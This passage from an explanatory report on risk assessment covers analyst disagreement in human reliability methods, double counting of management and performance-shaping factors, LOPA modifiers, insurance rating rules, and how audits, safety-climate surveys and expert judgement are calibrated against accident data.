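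For most tasks, the highest prediction was about ten to thirty times the lowest. For the ordinary tube rupture, it was about a thousand times the lowest, even though every team had correctly identified this as the easiest task. Three successes were too few to show which prediction was closest. The SPAR-H teams were less consistent with each other than teams using the other methods. One SPAR-H team gave nearly the same probability for every task, and the other gave probabilities that mostly rose with difficulty, but not for the hardest task.

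Forester and colleagues traced many of the differences to particular decisions:

- With one of the methods, estimating seven minutes instead of nine for the pump task could change the predicted probability of failure by a factor of 100.
- One team divided the work of isolating a generator into fourteen steps that could go wrong, and another into two.
- Two teams heard the same account of the crews' training from the trainers. One gave the crews credit for it, while the other discounted it because the accident was so difficult.

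Two teams sometimes arrived at similar probabilities for different reasons. For the same task, one team might attribute most of the risk to diagnosis and another to carrying out the action. The first finding would be a reason for clearer alarms or better training in recognising accidents, and the second for better controls.

The predictions varied less than in the first study, but Forester and colleagues could not tell why. Analysts who took part in both studies may have learned from the first, the visits may have helped, or American crews may have been easier for these analysts to predict. With four crews and two or three teams per method, the study was also too small to establish which method is best. The count of failures depended on the time limits. Three of the four crews failed a more complicated tube rupture task, which had a 40-minute limit, but all four eventually isolated the generator.

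### Disagreement larger than most multipliers

SPAR-H has been developed and tested far more than the socio-technical alignment score. Its developers defined every level in words, based many of the multipliers on earlier tables and revised the method twice in ten years. Organisations from ten countries took part in the first simulator study. Even so, estimates by competent analysts with the same information often differed by a factor of ten or more.

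Most of SPAR-H's multipliers are smaller than that. Raising a crew's training from nominal to high halves the estimated error rate, but if different teams made the estimates before and after the training, their disagreement could easily hide the improvement. As with BORA, the comparison is more credible than either estimate alone if one team makes both estimates and changes only the training rating.

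Better arithmetic would not remove much of this disagreement. The NRC found it easy to trace a SPAR-H result back to its multipliers, but much harder to learn why an analyst had chosen them. Methods such as ATHEANA rely less on a fixed list of factors and ask analysts to describe how and why a crew could misread an accident. These descriptions often matched what the crews did in the simulator, but the probabilities analysts derived from them were not necessarily more accurate.

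The NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body, later developed a method called IDHEAS to reduce the variation between analysts. The first study recommended that such hybrid methods combine a detailed account of how a crew might fail with a more structured way of turning that account into a number.

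## Double counting and shared causes

Double counting means letting one cause change a risk estimate more than once. Disagreement between teams shows that at least one of them is wrong, but double counting is an error in the arithmetic, so teams that follow the same method can all make it and still agree.

An exact definition helps to find it. Let K stand for everything the estimate already reflects, and B for a condition the analyst wants to add. The correct multiplier for B is:

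M = P(failure given B and K) / P(failure given K)

Analysts double count when they use a multiplier that someone worked out without accounting for K, because it repeats part of K's effect, which is already in the estimate. K can include the base rate, the factors already applied and the barriers in the event tree, and analysts can overlook any of these.

### Average management in the base rate

Insurers face a similar problem. They set standard prices, called manual rates, for the average member of a group, and then adjust the price for individual customers, as Sherwood (2001) explains in *Individual Risk Rating*. Industry failure rates likewise include the failures that average management causes, so a management factor should express only how far a site's management departs from the average.

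In the chlorine example, the base rate of operator failure is 0.2 across all stores, with a rate of 0.4 in the badly trained third and 0.1 elsewhere. The correct factor is therefore 0.4/0.2 = 2 for the badly trained stores and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for the others. An analyst who multiplied the base rate by 4, because operators in the badly trained stores fail four times as often as those elsewhere, would get 0.8. This is twice the true figure because the base rate already includes the failures in the badly trained stores.

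A regulator can check for this error across an industry, because the factors should average 1 over all the sites that supplied the base rate. Here the average is 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 1. Factors of 4 and 1 would average 2 and predict twice as many failures as the industry has. A scheme that only adds penalties fails this check unless, like ARAMIS, it starts from a well-run site instead of an average one.

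The error is harder to notice if the analyst has already updated the base rate with the site's own record. Suppose one store's operators fail four of ten emergency drills. By Bayes' theorem, the store now has a 92 per cent chance of belonging to the bad third, and its operators' failure probability is about 0.38. If an auditor then finds the training poor and applies the factor of 2, the estimate rises to 0.75. But even if the training were certainly poor, the probability would be only 0.4, so the audit should raise the estimate by at most about 7 per cent. Without the drill results, the same finding could have doubled the estimate.

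### Overlapping factors

SPAR-H multiplies its eight performance shaping factors as if each described something separate. *How Many Performance Shaping Factors are Necessary for Human Reliability Analysis?* (Boring, 2010) looked at SPAR-H analyses of 82 incident reports from American nuclear plants, which covered 651 subtasks. Ratings of available time and stress had a rank correlation of 0.67 for diagnosis and 0.50 for action. Ratings of training and work processes had a correlation of 0.55 for diagnosis.

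Boring presented these figures as an example rather than a definitive account, because the plants wrote the reports themselves and did not have to describe human performance in detail. But *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers* (Takao, Takeda and Kitada, 2022) gives almost the same correlation between time and stress, 0.651, for Korean incident reports.

Some of the overlap may come from the definitions. Laumann and Rasmussen (2014), in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*, point out that the SPAR-H manual treats time pressure as a kind of stress, while another guideline also allows it under available time. The quality of procedures has its own factor, but how well the crew uses them belongs to work processes. If a task has no procedure, the crew cannot use one, so an analyst might apply the multiplier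 of 50 for a missing procedure, the multiplier of 5 for poor work processes, or both. For a simple action with a base rate of 0.001, the estimate would be 0.05, 0.005 or 0.25, respectively.

Correlation alone does not prove double counting. Ice and darkness often occur together on winter roads, but each can still cause crashes of its own. What matters is how much the second condition adds once the analyst knows about the first, which is easiest to calculate with odds:

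odds of failure = average odds × ratio for short time × ratio for stress given short time

Each ratio compares how common a condition is among crews that fail and among crews that succeed. The figures in the table are invented.

| Condition | Per 100 failures | Per 100 successes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short of time | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Highly stressed | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Both | 45 | 8 | 5.6 |

Short time and stress each multiply the odds of failure by 5 when considered alone, but together they multiply the odds by only 5.6. Among crews short of time, 90 per cent of those that fail are stressed, but so are 80 per cent of those that succeed. Once short time has been counted, stress therefore multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If the average odds of failure are 1 to 99, an analyst who applies both factors of 5 gets a failure probability of 20 per cent instead of the correct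 5 per cent or so.

If time and stress had been unrelated within each group, both would have been present in 25 of the 100 failures and in 1 of the 100 successes. The combined ratio would then have been 25, and multiplying the two factors would have been correct.

Boring's correlations cannot supply such a table because incident reports mostly concern operations in which something went wrong, and the analyst also needs to know how often crews are rushed and stressed but still succeed. Park, Jung and Kim (2019), in *Inter-relationships between performance shaping factors for human reliability analysis*, used a simulator experiment as well as event reports, partly because a simulator can capture combinations of conditions that do not lead to an error.

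Takao and colleagues calculated how much smaller the multipliers for stress and complexity should be, given their correlation of 0.588 in the Korean reports. They assumed that a multiplier of 5 for complexity already includes the effect of the stress that usually comes with it, and divided the 5 between the two factors. Each multiplier of 5 falls to 2.59, and each multiplier of 2 to 1.53. For a highly complex task under extreme stress, the combined multiplier drops from 25 to 6.7. If the correlation were perfect, it would be 5, because the shared effect would be counted once. The adjustment also reduces the credit for good conditions, so the multiplier for an obvious diagnosis rises from 0.1 to 0.19.

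The size of these corrections depends on the assumption that the SPAR-H multipliers came from data in which stress and complexity occurred together. This is doubtful, because many of them came from older tables and from judgment. If the developers had a complex task under ordinary stress in mind when they chose the complexity multiplier of 5, it needs no reduction.

Another solution is to use fewer factors. Galyean, a co-author of SPAR-H's 2011 guidance, suggested three: the individual, the organisation and the environment. Boring agreed that the existing factors overlap, but argued that a long list helps analysts notice possible errors and engineers design control rooms. Telling an engineer that the "environment" is poor does not help much. Analysts could use the long list to look for problems and the short one for the multiplication.

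### One safeguard in two places

A safeguard can also reduce the estimate twice, once as a barrier in the event tree and again as a point in a score. Suppose the chlorine store installs a better gas alarm, which halves the operator's failure probability from 0.2 to 0.1. The frequency of the worst accident then falls from 0.002 to 0.001 a year. The management audit also has a question about alarms, and the new answer lowers the management factor from 1 to 0.8. The same alarm therefore reduces the calculated frequency again, to 0.0008 a year. In the hydrogen case, the AI monitor lowers the probability of a missed prediction in the event tree and also enters the alignment score. Flehmig and colleagues write that the factors in this score act on the same branches.

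The simplest correction is to leave the alarm question out of the score whenever the tree includes the alarm. The tree is the better place for the alarm because it shows which accidents the alarm can prevent. A new alarm might still deserve some credit in the score if stores that buy good alarms also tend to maintain their valves better. The factor should then reflect only the better valve maintenance, which an auditor could check directly.

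### One cause with several effects

Analysts who are anxious to avoid double counting can undercount instead. Poor management can weaken several barriers at once, and the estimate should include each of these effects.

Suppose something challenges three barriers once a year, each barrier fails with a probability of 0.1, and an accident happens only if all three fail. If the barriers fail independently, the accident has a frequency of 0.001 a year. An auditor then concludes that poor management doubles each barrier's failure probability.

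| Treatment of poor management | Calculation | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.001 |
| One factor of 2 on the total | 2 × 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Factor of 2 on each barrier | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.008 |
| Same factor on each barrier, equally likely to be 1 or 3 | ½ × 0.1³ + ½ × 0.3³ | 0.014 |

The risk rises eightfold, whereas applying a single factor of 2 to the total would only double it. In the last row, the auditor still expects a factor of 2 on average, but thinks the managers are equally likely to be ordinary (a factor of 1) or very bad (a factor of 3). Very bad management makes the accident 27 times as frequent, so the estimate rises to fourteen times the original, the average of 1 and 27.

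This increase occurs only because the barriers share the same managers. If three separate companies ran the barriers, and the auditor had the same doubt about each company independently, the average would still be 0.008. With shared managers, each failure is evidence about the next barrier. The first barrier fails with probability 0.2. Its failure raises the chance that the managers are very bad from 50 to 75 per cent, so the second fails with probability 0.25. A second failure raises that chance to 90 per cent, so the third fails with probability 0.28. Multiplying these three probabilities gives 0.014 again.

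If someone has found that badly managed plants have twice as many of these accidents, it is still correct to multiply the total by 2. Each barrier's failure probability would then be only about 26 per cent higher (the cube root of 2 is 1.26), assuming the effect is the same for all three barriers. Applying the factor of 2 to every barrier would count it three times. Analysts therefore need to know whether a factor describes barrier failures or whole accidents before applying it.

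The same arithmetic applies to AI risk reports in which several low factors depend on one belief about the model.

Shared causes matter most where the calculated risk is very low. If three independent barriers each fail one time in a hundred, all three fail together one time in a million. But if there is one chance in a thousand that a single maintenance mistake has disabled all three, nearly all the risk comes from that mistake. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Conditional Modifiers and Enabling Events*, consider calculated accident frequencies below 0.0001 a year meaningless because they think errors by the people who operate and maintain all the equipment very likely outweigh everything else at that level. They do not prove that the limit is exactly 0.0001.

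### Conditioning on the state of the organisation

An analyst can avoid both errors by treating management as a condition, m, on which every part of the tree depends:

accident frequency = Σ P(m) × f(m) × q₁(m) × q₂(m) × q₃(m)

The sum runs over the states of the organisation, such as good, average and poor. For each state, the analyst uses the frequency of initiating events and the barrier failure probabilities found in that state. An audit then changes only P(m), the probability of each state, so its findings enter the formula once but affect every barrier.

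In the chlorine example where stores with badly trained staff also have poorly maintained valves, both barriers fail together with probability 0.08 in a bad store and 0.005 in a good one. If an auditor is 90 per cent sure that a store is bad, the frequency of the worst accident rises from 0.003 a year for an uninspected store to about 0.0073. Drill results can also change P(m), but the analyst still has to check whether the auditor saw them before forming an opinion.

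The main drawback is the number of inputs. A tree with one initiating event and three barriers needs four numbers. With three states of management it needs fourteen: three initiating frequencies, nine failure probabilities and two probabilities for the states (the third follows because they add to 1). The values must average to the four base rates, which fixes four of the fourteen and leaves ten to find from data or judgment. The barriers may also share something other than management, such as a power supply, which the analyst has to model separately.

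A Bayesian network extends the method to several linked conditions, using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Each item in the diagram has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. For the rushed crew, arrows could run from available time to stress, and from both to error. Evidence that time is short then makes stress more likely, so a separate report of stress changes the estimated chance of error only by the information it adds to that evidence.

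Networks are appealing because they address a common problem. Groth (2009), in *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors*, observed interdependence in almost every set of shaping factors but found few methods that could account for it. Groth and Swiler later built a Bayesian network from SPAR-H's own guidance. But if an error depends on eight factors with three levels each, its table needs 6,561 rows (3⁸), ten times the number of subtasks in Boring's data. Developers can fill the table by assuming that the factors act separately, but that is the assumption that caused the original problem.

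The arrows also need evidence. Boring's correlation of 0.67 could mean that short time causes stress, that the definitions overlap, or that analysts who give one bad rating tend to give another. Park and colleagues consider statistical evidence for such links important, and researchers are still looking for it. *Analysis of Causal Relationships in Performance Shaping Factors* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines correlations with DEMATEL, which maps causes from experts' ratings.

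Requiring numbers can also limit what a model covers. CATS, a Dutch model, was meant to link airline management to the causes of air accidents. Lin (2011), who worked on it, reports in *Safety Management and Risk Modelling in Aviation* that the project's strong emphasis on quantification limited what it could include about management.

### Rules for reactors and chemical plants

Written rules against overlap take much less work than a network. SPAR-H has such a rule for its dependence correction, which applies when one human failure makes the next more likely. In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (2012), Whaley and Kelly advise analysts not to add the correction if the shaping factors already cover its cause. For example, stress that affects two tasks belongs in the stress rating of each. The correction is for causes that no factor covers, such as a mistaken belief about the accident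 or an organisational mindset that persists when a new crew takes over.

Whaley and Kelly applied the rule to a reactor that was losing cooling water during a shutdown. The crew could fail to notice the loss and then fail to inject more water in the 70 minutes before the core was damaged. They added no correction to the probability of the second failure, because the pumps would by then be malfunctioning and setting off alarms, which should change the crew's mind.

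Rating the same condition in every affected task produces the eightfold increase from the three-barrier example but not the fourteenfold increase, because the analyst treats the rating as certain. An analyst who is unsure whether a plant trains its crews badly would have to run the whole model once for each possibility and average the results.

Chemical companies have a similar problem in layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). This simplified method multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the failure probability of each protective layer, usually in powers of ten. Some companies also multiply by conditional modifiers, such as the probability that a release ignites or that somebody is nearby. Under LOPA's rules, the initiating event, protective layers and modifiers must be independent of one another, according to a presentation by Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016).

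The modifiers often duplicate the severity rating. Suppose a company tolerates a certain size of flammable release once in a hundred years, because it assumes that only one such release in ten will ignite and kill someone. An analyst calculates exactly that frequency for a tank, multiplies it by an ignition probability of 0.1, and concludes that the tank is ten times safer than it needs to be. But the company already allowed for ignition when it set the limit, so the tank has no safety margin. Bridges and colleagues write that the severity category usually includes the modifier already.

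Modifiers can also depend on each other or on the circumstances of the accident. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) warns that analysts cannot set the probability of death independently of the probability that someone is present, because both depend on where the analysts draw the edge of the danger zone. A wider zone is more likely to contain a worker, but a worker near its edge is less likely to die. The probability of presence also depends on how the accident starts. Workers might spend only a tenth of their time beside a tank, but they may go there to investigate an alarm. Bridges and colleagues therefore set the probability of presence to 1 if operators go to the area in response to an alarm, if human error starts the accident, or if the accident happens during a task that keeps workers nearby.

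Bridges and Dowell, who helped to create LOPA, opposed the publication of AIChE's *Guidelines for Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers in Layers of Protection Analysis* (2013). Bridges still joined the committee that wrote it, mainly to add warnings about misuse. When their firm later reviewed about 200 scenarios for a large client, it found that the client had misused the probability of presence roughly 90 per cent of the time. The reviewers applied their own rules, so others might have found fewer mistakes. But the client also had a strong incentive to apply such factors generously, because it could not meet its limit of one fatal accident in 100,000 years without them.

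### Rules for insurance

Insurers make a similar distinction between a customer's record and an inspector's opinion. American workers' compensation insurance, which pays for injuries at work, starts with a rate for the employer's type of business. Experience rating then adjusts the premium for the employer's past losses. NCCI's *ABCs of Experience Rating* explains that this adjustment compares each employer with the average employer in the same classification, so it reflects only how far the employer differs from that average. Schedule rating further adjusts the premium, based on judgment, for characteristics such as the safety of the premises.

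Judgments about management can easily overlap with the loss record that a formula already uses. *Workers Compensation Experience Rating* quotes the actuary Dorweiler, who argued that an employer's losses reflect the individuality of its management, because employers can correct defects and enforce safe practices. Suppose a factory has a standard premium of $100,000 and a poor injury record that raises it by 30 per cent. An inspector sees careless management and adds another 25 per cent, bringing the premium to $162,500. If the careless management caused the injuries, the factory pays for it twice. The extra charge would be easier to defend if the careless managers had taken over only last month, since the record would not yet reflect their work.

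Insurance rules restrict double counting. Under *3 Alaska Admin. Code § 29.420*, an insurer may not use schedule rating to duplicate anything in the manual rate, the classification or the experience rating. In Pennsylvania, PCRB's *Schedule Rating Plan* allows adjustments only for characteristics that past experience does not adequately reflect, but leaves the decision about which characteristics qualify to "the sole judgment of the underwriting carrier". An insurer could therefore follow the Pennsylvania rule in good faith and still count careless management twice.

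Washington State's administrative code (*WAC 284-24-100*) bars insurers from using schedule rating to change a premium by more than 25 per cent, and requires them to base the rating on an objective analysis and specific information. The cap keeps any error from double counting small, but it does not detect the double counting.

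## Calibration and predictive validity

A factor can be the wrong size even if no cause is counted twice. To show that an audit score of X justifies a factor of Y, researchers would have to score many plants without knowing their accident records, count failures at those plants for years, and find that plants that scored X failed Y times as often as the average plant.

Validating a management audit means checking three things: whether different assessors give the same plant roughly the same score, whether plants with worse scores have more accidents, and whether the factor applied to the risk estimate matches the size of the difference in accident rates. An audit could rank every plant correctly and still produce factors that are far too large.

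### The normalisation test

An analyst can partly check the size of the factors without new accident data, because the factors have to average 1 across the plants that supplied the base rate. If equal numbers of plants receive factors of 0.1, 1 and 10, the mean is (0.1 + 1 + 10)/3 = 3.7, and the method predicts 3.7 times as many failures as the plants had, even though the scale looks balanced because it divides the base rate by ten for good plants and multiplies it by ten for poor ones.

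Suppose 300 plants have 30 leaks a year between them, so the base rate is 0.1 leaks per plant per year. Auditors rate 100 plants as good, 100 as average and 100 as poor. The table's figures for actual leaks are invented.

| Rating | Factor | Predicted leaks | Prediction divided by 3.7 | Actual leaks | Correct factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 1 | 10 | 2.7 | 10 | 1 |
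| Poor | 10 | 100 | 27 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Total | | 111 | 30 | 30 | |

Dividing every factor by 3.7 corrects the total but not the individual predictions. The auditors ranked the three groups correctly, but poor plants leak only three times as often as good ones, while the factors imply a hundred times as often.

The management factor in API 581 has the same problem, because equal changes in score also multiply it by equal ratios. If companies' scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1,000, the average factor would be about 2.15, even though a company with the average score would have a factor of 1. The error is smaller if most scores are close to the middle. If scores were normally distributed around 500 with a standard deviation of 150, the average factor would be about 1.27.

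The test also limits how large a factor can be. If one plant in ten is poor, the factor for poor plants can be at most 10, and it reaches 10 only if no other plant ever fails. MANAGER's top factor of 100 can therefore apply to no more than one plant in a hundred. Even within the range of 0.5 to 8 that assessors had given by 1992, it takes fourteen plants at 0.5 to offset one at 8.

The average should give large plants more weight if the base rate is per vessel or per metre of pipe. Even a scale that passes the test may be useless, because randomly shuffling the correct factors among plants of equal size would still leave an average of 1.

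### Agreement between assessors

A score that depends heavily on who gives it cannot predict accidents well. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) reviews the evidence on quantitative risk assessment in general, including exercises in which several teams assessed the same plant from the same data. The teams' estimates of how likely a gas release was to kill civilians commonly differed by a factor of more than a thousand, and sometimes by as much as a million. The teams could choose their own methods, so assessors who share an audit manual should agree more closely.

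It is hard to know how much better MANAGER is, because Williams and Hurst called it "reasonably repeatable" but did not report a test in which two assessors independently audited the same site.

Surveys reduce the problem by averaging many opinions. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, analysed a survey of 2,876 people at 63 American nuclear sites, an average of 46 per site. Their figures imply that about 6 per cent of the variation in individual scores came from differences between sites and the rest from differences between colleagues. Averaging 46 people's scores gives a site score with a reliability of about 0.73, where 1 would mean that a different sample of staff would produce the same score. With three people, the reliability would be about 0.15. An auditor who interviews three people at a plant therefore needs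 documents and inspections to make up for the small sample.

### Testing audits against site records

Williams and Hurst tested MANAGER's scores against safety records, auditing the two chlorine companies before seeing any accident data. Company A's factor of 0.9 and Company B's factor of 1.7 implied that Company B would do about 1.9 times as badly. The companies then supplied their rates of reportable injuries for three periods between 1986 and 1991. Company B had 12.5, 10.3 and 8.0 injuries per thousand employees, and Company A had 8.7, 7.3 and 5.9.

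Williams and Hurst thought these figures broadly confirmed a twofold difference, but the ratio is only about 1.4 in each period. The audit correctly identified the worse company, but a random guess between the two would have had a 50% chance of doing the same. Two of the three periods had also ended by March 1988, before the companies' recent privatisation, so most of the data could not test a forecast.

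A European project then set out to "validate and calibrate" an audit of this kind with plant data and attitude surveys, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. *Measures of Safety Management Performance and Attitudes to Safety* (Hurst, 1996) describes how the study compared six sites' PRIMA scores and attitude questionnaires with their accident data. Anderson later called the approach successful and reported strong support from industry and the regulator, but gave no figures for how closely the scores matched the accidents.

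Six sites were too few to settle the matter anyway, because a correlation across six sites has to be stronger than about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The sites were also in four countries, where companies may record injuries differently. Even a perfect ranking would not have shown how large a factor to apply to a major release.

A score can look more predictive than it is if the auditors see the accident records before they assign it. In a doctoral thesis, Basri applied PRIMA to three sites and rated one poor, one average and one good. The assessors analysed accident records as part of the audit, so comparing the ratings with the same records would be partly circular. A fair test would use only accidents that happened after the audit.

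### Safety climate and injuries

Researchers have much more data on safety climate, which is what employees believe their organisation expects and rewards when it comes to safety. A survey costs less than an audit, and a company can give the same one to thousands of people.

Morrow and colleagues summarise three meta-analyses. Christian and colleagues (2009) found an average correlation of −0.39 between an organisation's safety climate and its accidents and injuries, based on six studies. Beus and colleagues (2010) found −0.24 for injury rates in eleven studies. Clarke (2006) found a correlation of 0.22 in 25 studies of accidents before the climate survey and 0.35 in six studies of accidents after it. In these studies too, accidents were fewer where the climate was better. Squaring these correlations shows that climate and accidents share between 5 and 15 per cent of their variation.

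These averages include a correction for unreliable measurement, so an actual survey would predict accidents somewhat less well. The link between climate and safe behaviour is stronger, with correlations from 0.43 to 0.61, but employees reported their own behaviour. Someone who has just praised the company's safety rules may be reluctant to admit ignoring them.

Studies of past accidents have a further problem, because an accident can change what employees think of their company. Clarke's results suggest that climate predicts future accidents better than it reflects past ones, but Beus and colleagues found a slight difference in the opposite direction.

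Comparing companies in different industries can also mislead. A logging company will probably have more injuries than an insurance office, even if its staff think better of their managers. *The relationship between safety climate and injury rates across industries* (2006) covers 33 companies. Companies with better safety climates had fewer injury claims, but the association disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how dangerous each industry was. With only 33 companies, the study could have missed a modest effect.

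Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, avoided this problem by comparing 62 sites of a single manufacturing company. They asked 7,728 employees to rate twelve statements about process safety and compared each site's answers with its fires, environmental releases and property damage in the year before and the year after the survey. These incidents are more similar to major accidents than minor injuries such as sprained ankles are.

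Five of the 144 correlations with incidents in the following year were statistically significant, fewer than the seven or so expected by chance. The result is slightly better than it sounds, because all five were in the expected direction and involved only two statements: that the site was good at routine housekeeping and that people corrected safety problems promptly. The strongest correlation, between housekeeping and small fires, was −0.44.

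Another statement, from a survey of BP's American refineries after the 2005 explosion at Texas City, was that operators could shut equipment down if safety devices failed. Answers to it had almost no relation to any type of incident, though they varied between sites as much as answers to any other statement. This result doesn't fit Payne and colleagues' suggestion that some statements failed to predict incidents because answers varied too little between sites in a company with such a strong safety record. The statement might still help to predict the most severe incidents, which were too rare to analyse.

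### Surveys and performance at nuclear sites

Morrow and colleagues could compare safety culture with a wider range of outcomes because American nuclear plants report so much about their operations. Staff answered the survey in the summer of 2010. The table shows the correlations between sites' overall scores and several measures of their performance in 2010 and 2011. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5 per cent level.

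| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Allegations to the regulator by site personnel | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Level of regulatory oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Human error rate | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Injury rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The 2011 figures test prediction better than the 2010 figures, which include events from before the survey. For unplanned shutdowns, the 2011 correlation of −0.27 is useful evidence that the survey score is related to safety, but the score accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation between sites.

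Morrow and colleagues also divided the survey into nine scales, such as training quality and willingness to raise concerns. Together, these accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in the next year's shutdowns, but nine sets of random numbers would account for about 15 per cent across 63 sites. Ratings of training quality had the strongest correlation with shutdowns in 2010, at −0.46, but in 2011 the correlation was only −0.09. An analyst who used the 2010 data to set a factor for training would have given it far too much weight in 2011.

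The scales predicted allegations to the regulator much better, accounting for 48 per cent of the variation in 2011. However, the people who make these allegations work at the same sites as the people who answer the survey, so the two measures may partly reflect the same discontent.

### From a correlation to a factor

Correlations of this size support much smaller factors than some industrial methods use. A correlation of r means that if a plant's score is one standard deviation worse than average, the best forecast of its failure rate is only r standard deviations worse. If failure rates vary by ratios, as the industrial factors assume, the range of factors that a score can justify is:

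justified range = (actual range of failure rates)^|r|

MANAGER's scale is based on a thousandfold variation in failure rates. If audit scores had a correlation of −0.39 with failure rates, the appropriate range would be a factor of 1,000^0.39, or about 15. With a correlation of −0.24, it would be a factor of about 5. The full thousandfold range would be right only if the audit predicted failure rates perfectly.

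This calculation is rough because the published correlations mostly concern injuries and do not measure ratios of failure rates. Chance also makes a site's annual accident count an imprecise measure of its underlying rate, which weakens the correlation. A good audit could therefore justify a range wider than 15, but its developers would have to demonstrate this.

The accuracy a factor needs depends on the decision. Rae and colleagues give the example of an aircraft system that is allowed at most one dangerous fault per million flight hours and has an estimated rate of 0.8. If an analyst multiplied that estimate by a management factor, 1.2 would keep the system within the limit, but 1.3 would put it over. None of the audits or surveys described here could distinguish 1.2 from 1.3, though they might be accurate enough for deciding which of two sites an inspector should visit first.

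### Minor injuries and major accidents

Researchers test audit scores against injuries because major accidents are too rare. In the chlorine example, the worst accident happens 0.002 times a year at an ordinary store. To test whether a poor audit score doubles that frequency, researchers could follow 300 ordinary stores and 300 poorly rated ones for twenty years. If it does, they would expect 12 accidents in the first group and 24 in the second, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' accident rates would still run from about 1 to 4.

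Williams and Hurst used the Heinrich triangle to defend the use of injury data. The triangle is the idea that many minor accidents underlie each serious one, so the number of minor accidents indicates the danger of a major one. This is reasonable when minor and major accidents have the same causes. For example, a company that ignores its own rules may have more falls and more chlorine leaks.

Most workplace injuries have little to do with the chemical process. Suppose falls, cuts and strains cause 90 per cent of a plant's injuries, and escaping chemicals cause the rest. If better handrails and gloves halve the falls, cuts and strains, the injury rate drops by 45 per cent, while the risk of a major release stays the same. An analyst who used the injury rate to set a management factor would nearly halve the estimated frequency of a major release. In the nuclear study, the overall culture score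 was related to reactor shutdowns in both years but not significantly to injuries in either.

The explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, on 25 September 1998 shows how much the two can differ. It killed two workers and severely disrupted Victoria's gas supply for two weeks. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins later pointed out that Esso Australia had no injuries in 1997 that made anyone miss a day's work, and had won an industry award for it. Six months before the explosion, a team from Exxon, the parent company, had audited Esso's safety management and reported favourably on it.

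The accident began when pumps that circulated warm oil stopped. A heat exchanger became so cold that its steel turned brittle, and it broke when operators restarted the flow of warm oil. A Royal Commission found that Esso had not trained the operators to recognise this danger. The company had also planned a systematic study of the hazards in that part of the plant but never carried it out. Exxon's auditors had not reported these problems.

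One explosion cannot prove that a favourable factor was wrong, because well-managed plants have accidents too. People are also more likely to remember a prize-winning plant that exploded than the many that did not. But the investigation showed why the good results were poor evidence. An injury rate doesn't measure whether operators understand brittle steel, and the auditors gave too much credit to a management system that omitted an important study. MANAGER has a section on formal safety studies, so an assessor who used it carefully might have noticed the omission.

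Small fires, releases and unplanned shutdowns test an audit better than falls and cuts do, because they involve some of the same equipment and safeguards as a disaster. But they cannot establish that the same factor applies to the worst accidents. If a poorly managed plant has twice as many small leaks as a well-managed one, and each is twice as likely to grow, it has four times as many large leaks.

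### Calibrating experts with seed questions

When there are too few accidents to set a factor, analysts often ask experts. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for testing the experts first. Analysts ask them seed questions, whose answers are known to the analysts but not to the experts. For the chlorine store, a seed question might be how many of last year's emergency drills at British stores ended with the valve still open.

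The experts give three values that they think meet these conditions: the low value has a 5 per cent chance of being too high, the middle value is equally likely to be too high or too low, and the high value has a 5 per cent chance of being too low. If an expert is well calibrated and answers twenty seed questions, on average one true answer should fall below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value.

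Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would match these proportions at least as badly by chance. A separate information score is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. The expert's weight is proportional to:

calibration × information

Analysts can also set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to experts who score below it. The table compares three hypothetical experts, with invented information scores.

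| Expert | True answers in each part | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 | 1 | 86% |
| B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 14% |
| C | 6, 4, 4, 6 | 0.000001 | 2.5 | 0% |

Expert C gives the most precise answers, but twelve of the twenty true values fall outside C's ranges, when only two should. Cooke's method gives C practically no influence on the result, compared with a third under equal weights, because precision can't make up for such poor calibration.

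In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke published a test of the method on 33 professional studies. Of the 320 experts, 227 had a calibration score below 0.05, so most gave ranges that were hard to reconcile with good calibration. This is a strong reason not to accept an expert's range for a management factor without a test.

Colson and Cooke calculated performance weights from 80 per cent of the seed questions in each study and tested the combined forecasts on the rest. On a score that multiplies calibration by information, performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. Their advantage came from more precise forecasts, since equal weights were better calibrated on the new questions. A regulator mainly worried about underestimating a risk might therefore prefer the wider ranges that equal weights produce.

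These tests only cover questions with known answers. An expert may know how often valves fail but have little idea how much bad management adds to the risk of a chlorine release. Seed questions for a management factor should therefore be about ratios, such as how many times more small leaks the worst-rated quarter of plants had than the best-rated quarter. Companies would first have to collect those figures, which analysts could also use to check the factor directly.

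## Adding a term for the chance that the analysis is wrong

Even a well-calibrated factor adjusts only the estimated risk of accidents in the model. If the analysts missed a hazard or misunderstood the chemistry, multiplying their answer by 2 does not correct the mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) proposed a separate term for the chance that the analysis is wrong. The paper mainly concerns physics experiments that might conceivably destroy the Earth, but its formula applies to any calculated risk.

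### Two ways for a disaster to happen

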